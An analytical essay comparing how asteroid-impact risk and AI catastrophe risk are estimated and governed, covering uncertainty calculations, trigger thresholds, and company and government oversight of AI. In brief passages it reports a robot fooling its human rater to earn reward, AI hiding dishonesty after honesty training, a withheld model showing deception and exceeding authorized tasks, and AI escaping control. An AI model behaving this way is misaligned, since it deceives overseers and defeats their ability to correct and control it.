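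On recovery, GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, found essentially no precedent for an event that killed a substantial fraction of the world's population. The Black Death is a partial precedent. Willis and colleagues cite estimates that it killed 30 to 50% of Europe's population in the 14th century, and European societies recovered. But the plague left fields and buildings intact, and most of the survivors already knew how to grow food. A modern city might find recovery much harder because it depends on electricity, fuel and deliveries from far away. Recovery might also be easier, since the survivors would have far more knowledge and equipment.

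Recovery from an AI catastrophe could involve a further difficulty, because an AI system that had caused it by taking control could still be operating afterwards and might obstruct any attempt to rebuild. The dust from an asteroid impact, by contrast, settles within a few years whatever people do.

### Gaps that asteroids do not have

Asteroid impact rates hardly change from one century to the next, so astronomers can use ancient craters to estimate today's danger. AI catastrophe has no such stable rate, and neither does nuclear war. Baum's institute tried to make up for the missing data on nuclear war by collecting 60 incidents that might have led to it.

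The list runs from a crisis over Iran in 1946 to a false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. The alert could have started a war only if someone with the authority to launch nuclear weapons had acted on it in the 38 minutes before officials corrected it. Nothing suggests that anyone came close to doing so. Scholars disagree about how close many of the other incidents came to war, so counting them does not give a probability of war.

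A similar list for AI would have another weakness, because the hazard changes with each generation of models. A 50-meter rock arriving at a given speed has the same energy now as it would have had in 1908, but a chatbot incident from 2023 may provide little evidence about a system that can work unsupervised for a day.

People and AI systems also react to attempts to measure or control them, whereas an asteroid's brightness does not change because astronomers are measuring it. Willis and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball by having a person watch through a camera and reward each apparent success. The robot learned to hover its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grab and earned the reward. Willis and colleagues also cite early evidence that training an AI system to be honest can make it better at hiding its dishonesty.

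People who estimate AI risk may have a stake in the answer. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, incentives and cultural outlook influence how people perceive global risks, perhaps most strongly when the size of the risk is uncertain. The summary cites the fossil fuel industry's efforts to play down global warming as a warning of what AI companies might do. Astronomers may also benefit from larger telescope budgets, but other observatories can check their orbit calculations.

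AI can cause a catastrophe by making another one more likely, so uncertainty about the other catastrophe's probability carries over to estimates of AI risk. Willis and colleagues found estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%. If AI made nuclear war 10% more likely than it would otherwise be, that would add almost nothing at the bottom of the range and about eight percentage points at the top. Asteroid risk has a small version of this problem, since a government could mistake an airburst for an attack.

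### Which uncertainty matters more?

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters where the gaps lie. If risk *R* is probability *P* times loss *L*, then taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log R = log P + log L

If the errors in *P* and *L* are independent, their variances, a measure of how widely the plausible values spread, also add up:

Var(log R) = Var(log P) + Var(log L)

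Suppose "uncertain by a factor of *k*" means that the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by *k* and the estimate multiplied by *k*, with the same confidence each time. Each variance is then proportional to (log *k*)². For a risk whose probability is uncertain by a factor of 2 and whose loss is uncertain by a factor of 30, the share of the variance that comes from the loss is:

(log 30)² ÷ [(log 2)² + (log 30)²] = 2.18 ÷ 2.27 = 96%

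The table compares this with a risk whose probability is the less certain of the two.

| Invented example | Like an asteroid | Like AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in probability | factor of 2 | factor of 100 |
| Uncertainty in loss | factor of 30 | factor of 10 |
| Share of variance from probability | 4% | 80% |
| Share of variance from loss | 96% | 20% |
| Uncertainty in risk | factor of 32 | factor of 172 |
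| Same, if the probability were known exactly | factor of 30 | factor of 10 |
| Same, if the loss were known exactly | factor of 2 | factor of 100 |

In the asteroid example, measuring the probability perfectly would reduce the overall uncertainty only from a factor of 32 to a factor of 30. Research on the loss would reduce it far more. For real asteroids, that means studying how food systems and governments behave when harvests fail. Telescopes would still be worth paying for because they find objects that people might need to deflect, but they would do little to improve estimates of the damage from a large impact.

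In the AI example, improving the probability estimate should come first. Another survey of the same experts would probably not help much, since it would measure their opinions more precisely without adding evidence. Realistic tests of how much AI helps attackers and careful records of incidents are more likely to help. Studies of how societies cope with extreme stress matter less for AI given these numbers, but they would improve both the asteroid and AI estimates, while a new telescope or hacking test would improve only one.

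The shares show where the uncertainty is, but not how much it would cost to reduce or whether reducing it would change a decision. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett 2017) offers a way to value research that reduces uncertainty, based on how much more cost-effective it could make risk reduction, and illustrates the method with two types of near-Earth object. For planetary defense, Boslough points out that planners can estimate the cost of surveys and deflection studies from budgets, but that the losses these would prevent are harder to quantify.

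### Why the calculation breaks down for AI

The calculation assumes that errors in probability and loss are unrelated. This is reasonable for an asteroid of known size, because an error in its estimated orbit has nothing to do with whether a country will ban grain exports. For AI, the same decisions often affect both probability and loss.

Suppose a government has to decide how quickly to let AI systems run power grids, hospitals and banks. In this invented example, a cautious rollout has a 1% chance of a disaster that would harm 10 million people, and a hasty one has a 10% chance of a disaster that would harm a billion. An analyst who thinks the two rollouts are equally likely might multiply the average probability (5.5%) by the average loss (505 million) and expect about 28 million people to be harmed. The correct figure is about 50 million, because the higher probability and the higher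 loss occur together.

Probability and loss can also move in opposite directions. Baum gives the example of nuclear weapons, which may make a major war less likely but more destructive. A safeguard that prevents most small AI failures could lead people to rely on AI for more important work, so that the rare remaining failures do more damage.

When the errors are related, the variance of the risk gains another term, twice the covariance of log *P* and log *L*. In the AI example, a correlation of 0.5 raises the overall uncertainty from a factor of 172 to about 440, while a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to about 54. The shares of 80% and 20% also lose their meaning, because part of the variance now comes from probability and loss jointly. Analysts can avoid some of this by estimating the risk separately for each choice, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it asked experts about slow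 and rapid AI progress.

### Does ignorance about asteroids imply ignorance about AI?

Baum argued that a poor understanding of asteroid risk implies a poor understanding of other global risks too. The argument is strongest where the risks share a step in the causal chain. An asteroid is about as simple as a hazard can be, because it arrives at one moment, obeys known laws and has no strategy. If researchers still cannot say how many people would die in the famine after an impact, their ignorance must be largely about society. That ignorance also applies to every other global catastrophe, because each would happen to the same society.

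This argument does not require asteroid risk to be the best understood overall, and it is safer without that premise because other risks may have better evidence on consequences. Willis and colleagues consider the indirect effects of nuclear war better studied than those of many other global risks. It would be wrong to infer from the asteroid literature that nobody has studied famine after a nuclear war. An inference from one risk to another holds for a given link only if the two risks share that link or someone has checked the evidence for both.

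Baum's own later work contains an objection to extending the inference to AI. Baum argued in 2024 that, for most global risks, moderate scenarios are the hardest to judge because they become catastrophes only through complicated chains of events such as war and disease. The route to catastrophe is clearer in extreme scenarios. Baum named runaway AI as one of the exceptions to this pattern, describing it as a case in which the destruction of all life on Earth would be unavoidable.

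If that is right, the severity of some AI scenarios is less uncertain than that of a kilometer-sized asteroid impact. A scenario in which AI kills everyone has only one possible death toll, while NASA's table gives a range from zero deaths to a fifth of humanity for a 200,000-megaton impact. On Morrison and colleagues' figures, an impact of that energy corresponds to an asteroid about 1.1 km wide.

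Extinction is certain in the runaway AI scenario because the scenario assumes a system able and inclined to destroy all life. All the uncertainty is then about whether such a system will exist. An asteroid scenario can be defined in the same way by choosing a larger asteroid. Willis and colleagues state that an object about 10 km wide, like the one that ended the dinosaurs, would cause human extinction unless people had prepared well in advance. A runaway AI is better compared with that object than with a kilometer-sized one.

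The objection does point to a real difference, however. In Chapman and Morrison's estimate, most of the total risk comes from asteroid impacts near the global threshold, where the death toll is most uncertain, and extreme impacts contribute little. For AI, nobody has shown that extreme outcomes are much rarer than moderate ones. Their severity is the clearest, but they could contribute most of the risk or almost none of it.

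Good evidence on probability also limits how much ignorance about severity can matter. Suppose any undiscovered asteroid wider than a kilometer would kill all eight billion people if it hit. The chance of such an impact in the coming century is about 1 in 130,000, so the average would be roughly 600 deaths a year. Learning more about the effects on harvests or governments could not raise that average, because it already assumes everyone dies. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecasts for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 were 0.38% and 3%, which work out to about 400,000 and 3 million deaths a year. Neither is an upper limit, because no count of past events or physical law rules out a much higher figure.

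## What should humility mean when a decision has to be made?

Nobody knows how many people would starve after a large asteroid impact, or how likely an AI system is to escape human control, but governments and companies still have to decide what to do about both. In planetary defense, space agencies avoid part of this difficulty by agreeing in advance on thresholds at which someone must take a stated action. They choose thresholds that astronomers can check without estimating a death toll.

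### Trigger thresholds for asteroids

Two international groups share the work. IAWN issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), a forum of space agencies, works out how spacecraft could respond. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) gives three thresholds:

| Action | Chance of impact | Width of asteroid | Time to impact |
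|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | over 1% | over 10 m | no limit |
| Civil authorities begin to prepare | over 10% | over 20 m | within 20 years |
| SMPAG begins to plan missions | over 1% | over 50 m | within 50 years |

If astronomers know only an asteroid's brightness, they can use that instead of its width. No one has to estimate deaths, so a dispute about famine cannot delay a warning.

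The thresholds still reflect some judgement about consequences. Most objects wider than 10 meters could have effects that reach the ground. The 20-meter limit reflects the surprising damage at Chelyabinsk, where the object was about 18 meters wide. SMPAG describes 1% as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. Civil preparation starts at 10%, when astronomers can work out which strip of the Earth is at risk. Mission planning starts earlier because a spacecraft may first have to visit the asteroid, perhaps to leave a radio transponder that makes its orbit easier to track.

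A 1% threshold mostly produces false alarms. If the probabilities are accurate, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that reach 1% will miss. These false alarms are tolerable because warnings impose little burden and are rare. According to IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025), an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 reaches a 1% chance of impact about once in 50 years.

2024 YR4 was the first asteroid to set off a formal warning. IAWN sent the warning to the United Nations two days after the probability of impact passed 1%, and the UN passed it on to member states. The committee then decided that it would write again if the probability rose above 10%, if it was still above 1% when telescopes lost sight of the asteroid, or if it fell below 1%, which would be the all-clear.

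SMPAG decided it was too early to act. The asteroid's estimated width was 40 to 90 meters and the group's threshold was 50, so even a precise limit left room for judgement. Crossing that threshold would only have started planning. The American *NEO Impact Threat Protocols* (2021) call for an analysis of each mission's risks and benefits before anyone launches a spacecraft, and for benchmarks that show when to recommend a mission. Someone still has to weigh the consequences at that stage, but astronomers should know much more about the asteroid by then.

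### Baum's policy boundaries

Agencies can use trigger thresholds to decide what to do about an asteroid they have found. They must also decide which sizes are worth searching for, and that depends on how small an asteroid could cause a global catastrophe. Baum's answer is to use policy boundaries, an idea from research on human damage to the global environment. A policy boundary is a limit for action set on the cautious side of a threshold whose position is unknown, much as a hiker in fog stops well short of where a cliff edge might be.

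Baum proposes boundaries, in asteroid diameter, of 100 meters for worldwide environmental effects and 1 meter for accidental nuclear war. The 100-meter boundary is very cautious. Chapman and Morrison's 1.5 km asteroid is 15 times as wide, so at the same density and speed it has about 3,400 times the energy. A 100-meter asteroid like the fictional 2026 PDC27 would release about 45 megatons, while NASA's table shows no worldwide effects even at 40,000 megatons. Uncertainty about the threshold is a reason to leave a margin, but it does not explain why the boundary should be 100 meters rather than 50 or 300.

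The 100-meter boundary would be fairly cheap to apply, because American surveys already aim to find objects wider than 140 meters. Boslough estimates in *Defending the Only Home That We Have Ever Known* that speeding up asteroid discovery 100-fold would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, to pay for at least one infrared space telescope and many more ground telescopes. Objects of this size hit Earth only once in thousands of years, so agencies would rarely have to pay for a deflection.

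Applying the 1-meter boundary means changing how armed forces react to an unexplained explosion, because astronomers rarely spot such small objects before they hit. In 2018 an object exploded over the Bering Sea with an energy of 173 kilotons, and the US military assessed it as a possible nuclear event. Baum recommends teaching military and political leaders about impacts, and alerting them whenever astronomers see an object coming. These steps would cost little, but they require rival governments to trust each other's data.

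Both boundaries rest on Baum's principle that greater uncertainty about the consequences calls for more aggressive risk reduction. Uncertainty can justify more action even though an impact might also do less harm than expected. Deaths cannot fall below zero, so the worse-than-expected outcomes can outweigh the better-than-expected ones, as they did in NASA's 2023 exercise.

### When the possible loss has no limit

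The usual rule for public spending is to buy a safeguard if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Boslough accepts this rule for asteroids too small to cause a global catastrophe. For larger ones, the possibility of an infinite loss creates what he calls a "global catastrophe singularity".

The economist Martin Weitzman described a related problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer a person is. They also have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and their uncertainty about it makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve suggests. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines these two points: as disasters get larger, their probability falls as a power of their size, but the harm grows exponentially.

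An invented example shows what happens. Let a disaster of size *s* have a probability of 1/*s*⁴ and a harm of 2ˢ:

| Size | Probability | Harm | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,024 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 million | 6.6 |
| 40 | 1 in 2.6 million | 1.1 trillion | 430,000 |

The rarer the disaster, the more it adds to the total, which therefore has no limit.

One remedy is to cap the loss, which Weitzman does by setting a minimum level of consumption based on the value people place on avoiding death. If that value is 100 times a person's consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level. If it is 1,000 times, the minimum is 0.1%. The cap makes the result finite, but the result still depends heavily on the value of a whole civilization, which nobody knows. The problem disappears only if there is good evidence that the damage is limited.

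Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses an asteroid to show what is wrong with the assumptions. Suppose deflecting a killer asteroid costs $10 trillion. A society with the preferences in Weitzman's model would pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10²⁰, and no real society behaves like that. Extreme outcomes do not always lead to an infinite loss either. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the expected loss is finite if:

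α < k + 2

Here *α* measures how strongly people dislike very low consumption, and *k* is smaller when extreme losses are more likely. The expected loss is finite when *α* = 2.5 and *k* = 1.5 but infinite when *α* = 3.5 and *k* = 1.

Nordhaus also suggests a practical test of whether extreme cases change the decision. Planners might decide to keep buildings 100 meters from a fault after considering earthquakes that come once a century. They can repeat the analysis with the thousand-year earthquake, then the ten-thousand-year one. If the best distance hardly changes, they can ignore anything rarer. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 meters, there is no best distance, and they cannot base the decision on expected loss. By the same reasoning, an asteroid too large for anyone to deflect adds nothing to the case for a deflection program, however terrible its impact would be.

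Corey Dethier observes that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in a political decision. People disagree about the same question for AI. It matters less for asteroids, whose expected death toll has an upper limit. Without such a limit for AI, the least supported disasters may determine the result if an analyst includes every conceivable one.

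### Caution and the risks it creates

Caution can replace calculation, but scientists and engineers use the word "conservative" differently. Boslough explains that a conservative estimate in science stays close to what researchers already expect, which tends to play down a danger. A conservative assumption in engineering allows for unlikely but severe events, as when engineers build a bridge with a large margin of strength. Planetary defense mostly uses the engineering meaning.

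RAND found no compelling evidence that AI could take control from humanity within 30 years. A cautious scientist might stop at that finding, while a cautious engineer would ask for evidence that AI could not do so.

Some precautions are dangerous in a way that extra steel in a bridge rarely is. Nuclear explosives for deflecting asteroids are the clearest example. *The Worst Case* (Marks, 2022) argues that planetary defense pays too much attention to probability and too little to the size of the loss. An object as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs might be undetectable until it was near Jupiter's orbit, and could then arrive in less than a year. Preparing a mission from scratch would take far longer, and the only mature technology powerful enough is nuclear. Marks therefore wants nuclear devices ready to launch or already in position.

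Those devices could also be used in a war, or go off by accident. Even a successful mission could cause a conflict. If the United States pushed an asteroid away from its own territory, the predicted impact point might pass over Moscow before leaving the Earth. Marks accepts these dangers, but replies that any technology able to deflect such an object could do comparable harm, so waiting for a safer one may achieve nothing.

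By a rough calculation, even a tiny increase in the risk of war would cancel the benefit. Boslough puts impacts by 10 km asteroids at one every 100 million years. If each killed eight billion people, the average would be 80 deaths a year. But surveys would already have found an asteroid that large on a collision course, which leaves mainly comets. Marks cites an estimate that comet impacts are about 100 times rarer than asteroid impacts, which would reduce the average to 0.8 deaths a year. Assuming a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, keeping the devices ready would cause more deaths than it prevented if it raised the annual chance of war by more than 1 in 125 million.

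Nobody could measure a change that small. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive would accept a larger change, but would still have to guess whether the program stayed within that limit.

*Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) could not determine whether a nuclear deflection program would raise or lower overall risk. If other methods are available, only the largest and most imminent threats may require nuclear explosives. The program's effect on war is harder to judge. In a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum leans toward a net increase in risk, with low confidence. The Arms Control Association's *Planetary Defense* also warns that a nuclear program would severely challenge long-standing international legal restrictions that help preserve nuclear restraint.

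Baum's institute lists advanced AI as another such trade-off, since it could reduce some global risks while creating new ones. A government that delays a dangerous AI system may also delay a vaccine or a tool for repairing insecure software, so advice to err on the side of caution is useful only when people know which option is more cautious.

### Paying for better information

When the safer choice is unclear, it may be worth doing research first. Barrett uses a simplified comparison of two safeguards to show how to estimate the value of that research. A program to track and deflect asteroids would cost $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion. A year's food for seven billion people, at $0.70 a day each, would cost about $1.8 trillion.

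| Reduction in the annual chance of catastrophe per $1 trillion spent | Deflection | Food stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only asteroids and comets | 40 in a million | 2 in a million |
| Counting nuclear war as well | 40 in a million | 100 in a million |

Deflecting asteroids is 20 times as cost-effective as stockpiling food if impacts are the only danger considered. If nuclear war is considered too, the stockpile is two and a half times as cost-effective as deflection, because people could eat the food after either disaster. A space agency and a food ministry could therefore agree on every number and still reach opposite conclusions if they considered different dangers.

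Barrett then estimates that a decision-maker should pay up to $400 million to remove all the uncertainty if only impacts count, and up to $2 billion if nuclear war counts too. Research is usually worth most when it might change the choice. With impacts alone, deflection is the better option in 99.9% of the simulations, so research is unlikely to change the choice. It is more likely to do so when nuclear war is included, because the stockpile is then better in only 80% of them.

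These values depend on the model's input ranges. Barrett assumed that the annual chance of nuclear war was most likely 1 in 10,000 and at most 1 in 1,000, and described the whole example as illustrative. Real research also removes only part of the uncertainty, and it takes time. A two-year study of a known asteroid may finish decades before the impact. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, that length would grow a hundredfold in two years, so a study of today's AI systems might describe ones that hardly anyone still used by the time it finished.

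### Policies that suit many estimates

Robust choice requires less knowledge of the probabilities. Decision-makers look for a policy that does reasonably well across many estimates, rather than the best policy for one. Food reserves are an example because they help after an impact, a volcanic eruption or a war, and people can eat the food before it expires if no disaster comes.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar for AI. They want governments to adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They say governments should also respond more quickly to new evidence, and could use forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects, which are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary.

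This advice has several strengths. Governments can adopt such policies without first settling a dispute that may never be settled, and nobody has to give up a freedom because of a number that others consider a guess. If the fear of AI turns out to be exaggerated, the public still benefits from the policies.

But the test covers only the low end of the range of risk. A reader of the essay asked whether policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. A village that prepares only for ordinary floods may clean its drains every year and never build a dike. Similarly, better computer security is worth having whatever the risk from AI, but it may be far too little if AI systems could take control of the networks it protects.

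### A break-even example

A break-even calculation shows when the two sides really need to settle their disagreement. If a measure costs *C* and would completely prevent a loss *L*, it is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above:

p = C ÷ L

A $10 billion measure to prevent a $10 trillion loss is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 0.1%, and a $1 trillion measure is worthwhile if it is above 10%. The table applies these thresholds to four estimates from the forecasting tournament and the later study of people with opposing views. Those estimates were for extinction or a similar catastrophe, not a $10 trillion loss, so here they only show how far opinions differ.

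| Whose estimate | Probability | Expected loss | Net benefit of $10 billion measure | Net benefit of $1 trillion measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.12% | $12 billion | $2 billion | −$988 billion |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | $38 billion | $28 billion | −$962 billion |
| AI specialists | 3% | $300 billion | $290 billion | −$700 billion |
| Worried group | 20% | $2 trillion | $1.99 trillion | $1 trillion |

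All four would buy the cheap measure, although their estimates differ by a factor of about 170. Only the worried group would buy the expensive one. The superforecasters and the specialists would make the same decision about both measures, although their estimates differ by a factor of eight.

This also shows which research is worth paying for. Finding out whether the true figure is 0.38% or 3% would change neither decision. But suppose a government considers 3% and 20% equally likely. If it buys the $1 trillion measure without further research, its average net benefit is $150 billion. If it could learn the true figure first, it would buy the measure only if the figure was 20%, and the average would rise to $500 billion, so learning the figure is worth up to $350 billion.

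The agreement on the cheap measure is fragile. If it prevented only half the loss, the break-even probability would double to 0.2%, and the skeptics would refuse it. The size of the loss matters just as much. Martin Rees's assumptions about a major asteroid impact give a loss of $4,000 trillion, and the $1 trillion measure would then need a probability of only 0.025% to break even. All four would buy it, which is the result Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

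Their strongest answer is that restricting AI development would raise the risk. If so, restriction is a bad policy when the probability of catastrophe is 0.12% and a worse one when it is 20%. Two people who agree on the probability can still disagree about the policy if one expects it to work and the other expects it to backfire.

It is also unclear what the probability refers to. For an asteroid, it is the chance of impact if nobody intervenes. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline. Without human activity there would be no AI, and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that do what they ask. A forecaster who says 3% has therefore already assumed some safety work, so adding a safeguard from that list would reduce the risk by less than the calculation suggests.

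The arithmetic partly supports the reader who worried about high risks. A $10 billion security program that pays for itself by reducing ordinary crime, and also prevents a tenth of the loss from an AI catastrophe, would pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test. But if the chance of catastrophe is 20%, it would leave an expected loss of $1.8 trillion. A government that buys the $1 trillion measure when the chance is 0.38% makes the opposite mistake and wastes almost all the money.

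Planetary defense suggests a compromise, which is to take the cheap steps now, prepare the expensive ones, and agree on what evidence would trigger them. SMPAG can plan a mission at a 1% chance of impact without launching it. For AI, a government could draft emergency powers and train inspectors before it knows whether it will need them. This works only if the evidence arrives early enough to act on and somebody other than the regulated company can see it.

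### How companies and governments decide about AI

AI companies already use trigger thresholds in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. These thresholds resemble the asteroid system, because capability is the part of AI risk that people can measure best. Other high-risk industries have stricter requirements. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, nuclear reactor operators in the United States must show that the chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and that the chance of a large release of radioactivity is below 1 in a million. For 100 reactors, the first limit allows an average of one damaged core a century.

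The French limit for core damage is ten times stricter. British regulators rely less on numbers and require operators to keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it was worth. In all three countries, a public agency decides what risk is acceptable, the operator must prove that its plant complies, and inspectors check. Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies mostly govern themselves, with loosely defined thresholds and responses.

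An AI company could not simply copy the reactor limits, because there are no failure rates from which to calculate a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing control. It could copy the division of labor. Recent decisions differ in what triggers them, who checks and what happens next:

| Practice | Trigger | Who checks | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid warning | Over 1% chance, over 10 m wide | Several independent orbit centers | IAWN notifies the UN and SMPAG |
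| Company capability thresholds | Test results | Mostly the company | Safeguards or limited access |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to meet company standards | OpenAI | No release |
| Embedded evaluators | Agreement with the company | Outside specialists | Published findings, with some redactions |
| White House Accord | Calendar dates | Auditors the companies hire | Minimum standards for internal controls |

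Anthropic first restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In June, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic, June 2026). Anthropic responded to a measured ability without waiting for an estimate of the damage, but it also judged for itself how serious the ability was and when the safeguards were good enough.

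In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior, not only its abilities. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

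This is good evidence that a safety test can stop a commercial product, but weaker evidence that the standard was set at the right level, because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided how to respond to the results. Withholding a model from customers also does not determine how the company may use it internally, which matters if the danger is that the system will escape control.

Outside evaluators address part of this weakness. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes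 independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators can see evidence that outsiders cannot, and they can contradict the company in public. Unlike bank examiners, however, they do not work for an authority that can impose penalties, and their right to publish does not let them stop a release. An agreement would be closer to the asteroid system if it specified which findings would oblige the company to act, and how soon.

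The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. In December, the White House announced that six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have a common standard to check against.

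Deadlines help build institutions because they make delay visible, but they stay the same whether a company's next model is harmless or able to shut down a power grid. Whether the Accord will work like a trigger threshold depends on what the standards contain. A standard that only requires a company to have a risk assessment process would be easy to audit but could still allow the release of a dangerous model.

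### A Torino scale for AI

A public hazard scale might make such decisions easier to follow. Dorigo, a scientist writing on the website Science 2.0, proposed one for AI modeled on the Torino scale for asteroids. It combines five bands of likelihood with three levels of severity:

| Severity | Score |
|---|---|
| Low: limited to one place or field | 0 to 4, rising with likelihood |
| Medium: major disruption of society | 4 to 8, rising with likelihood |
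| High: a threat to humanity's existence | 9 if the chance is below 1 in 10,000, otherwise 10 |

Dorigo applied the bands to seven threats, including job losses, autonomous weapons and a superintelligence with goals that conflict with humanity's.

Evidence hardly changes the score at the top of the scale. A threat to humanity's existence scores 9 even if its chance is one in a billion, which is higher than the score for a major social disruption that is almost certain. It scores 10 whether the chance is 0.38% or 20%, so the superforecasters' and the worried group's estimates would get the same score. The Torino scale, by contrast, gives even a very large asteroid a 0 if its chance of impact is low enough.

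Dorigo acknowledges that the likelihoods are arbitrary, the severity levels are debatable, and the scores cannot justify decisions such as where to spend money. The scores are meant to start a discussion and make people state what they disagree about. A rough scale may be enough for that, although a reader who sees a "10" could easily mistake it for a measurement.

The Torino scale works because it rates one asteroid at a time and changes when new observations come in. The rating for 2024 YR4 rose from 0 to 3 in about a month and then fell back to 0. With "superintelligence", there is no object to observe and no measurement that would lower the score. A more useful AI scale would rate a particular model for a particular danger, such as cyberattacks, using its test results, the number of people with access and the strength of its safeguards. Each level would also need to specify an action,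 and someone outside the company would need to confirm the score.
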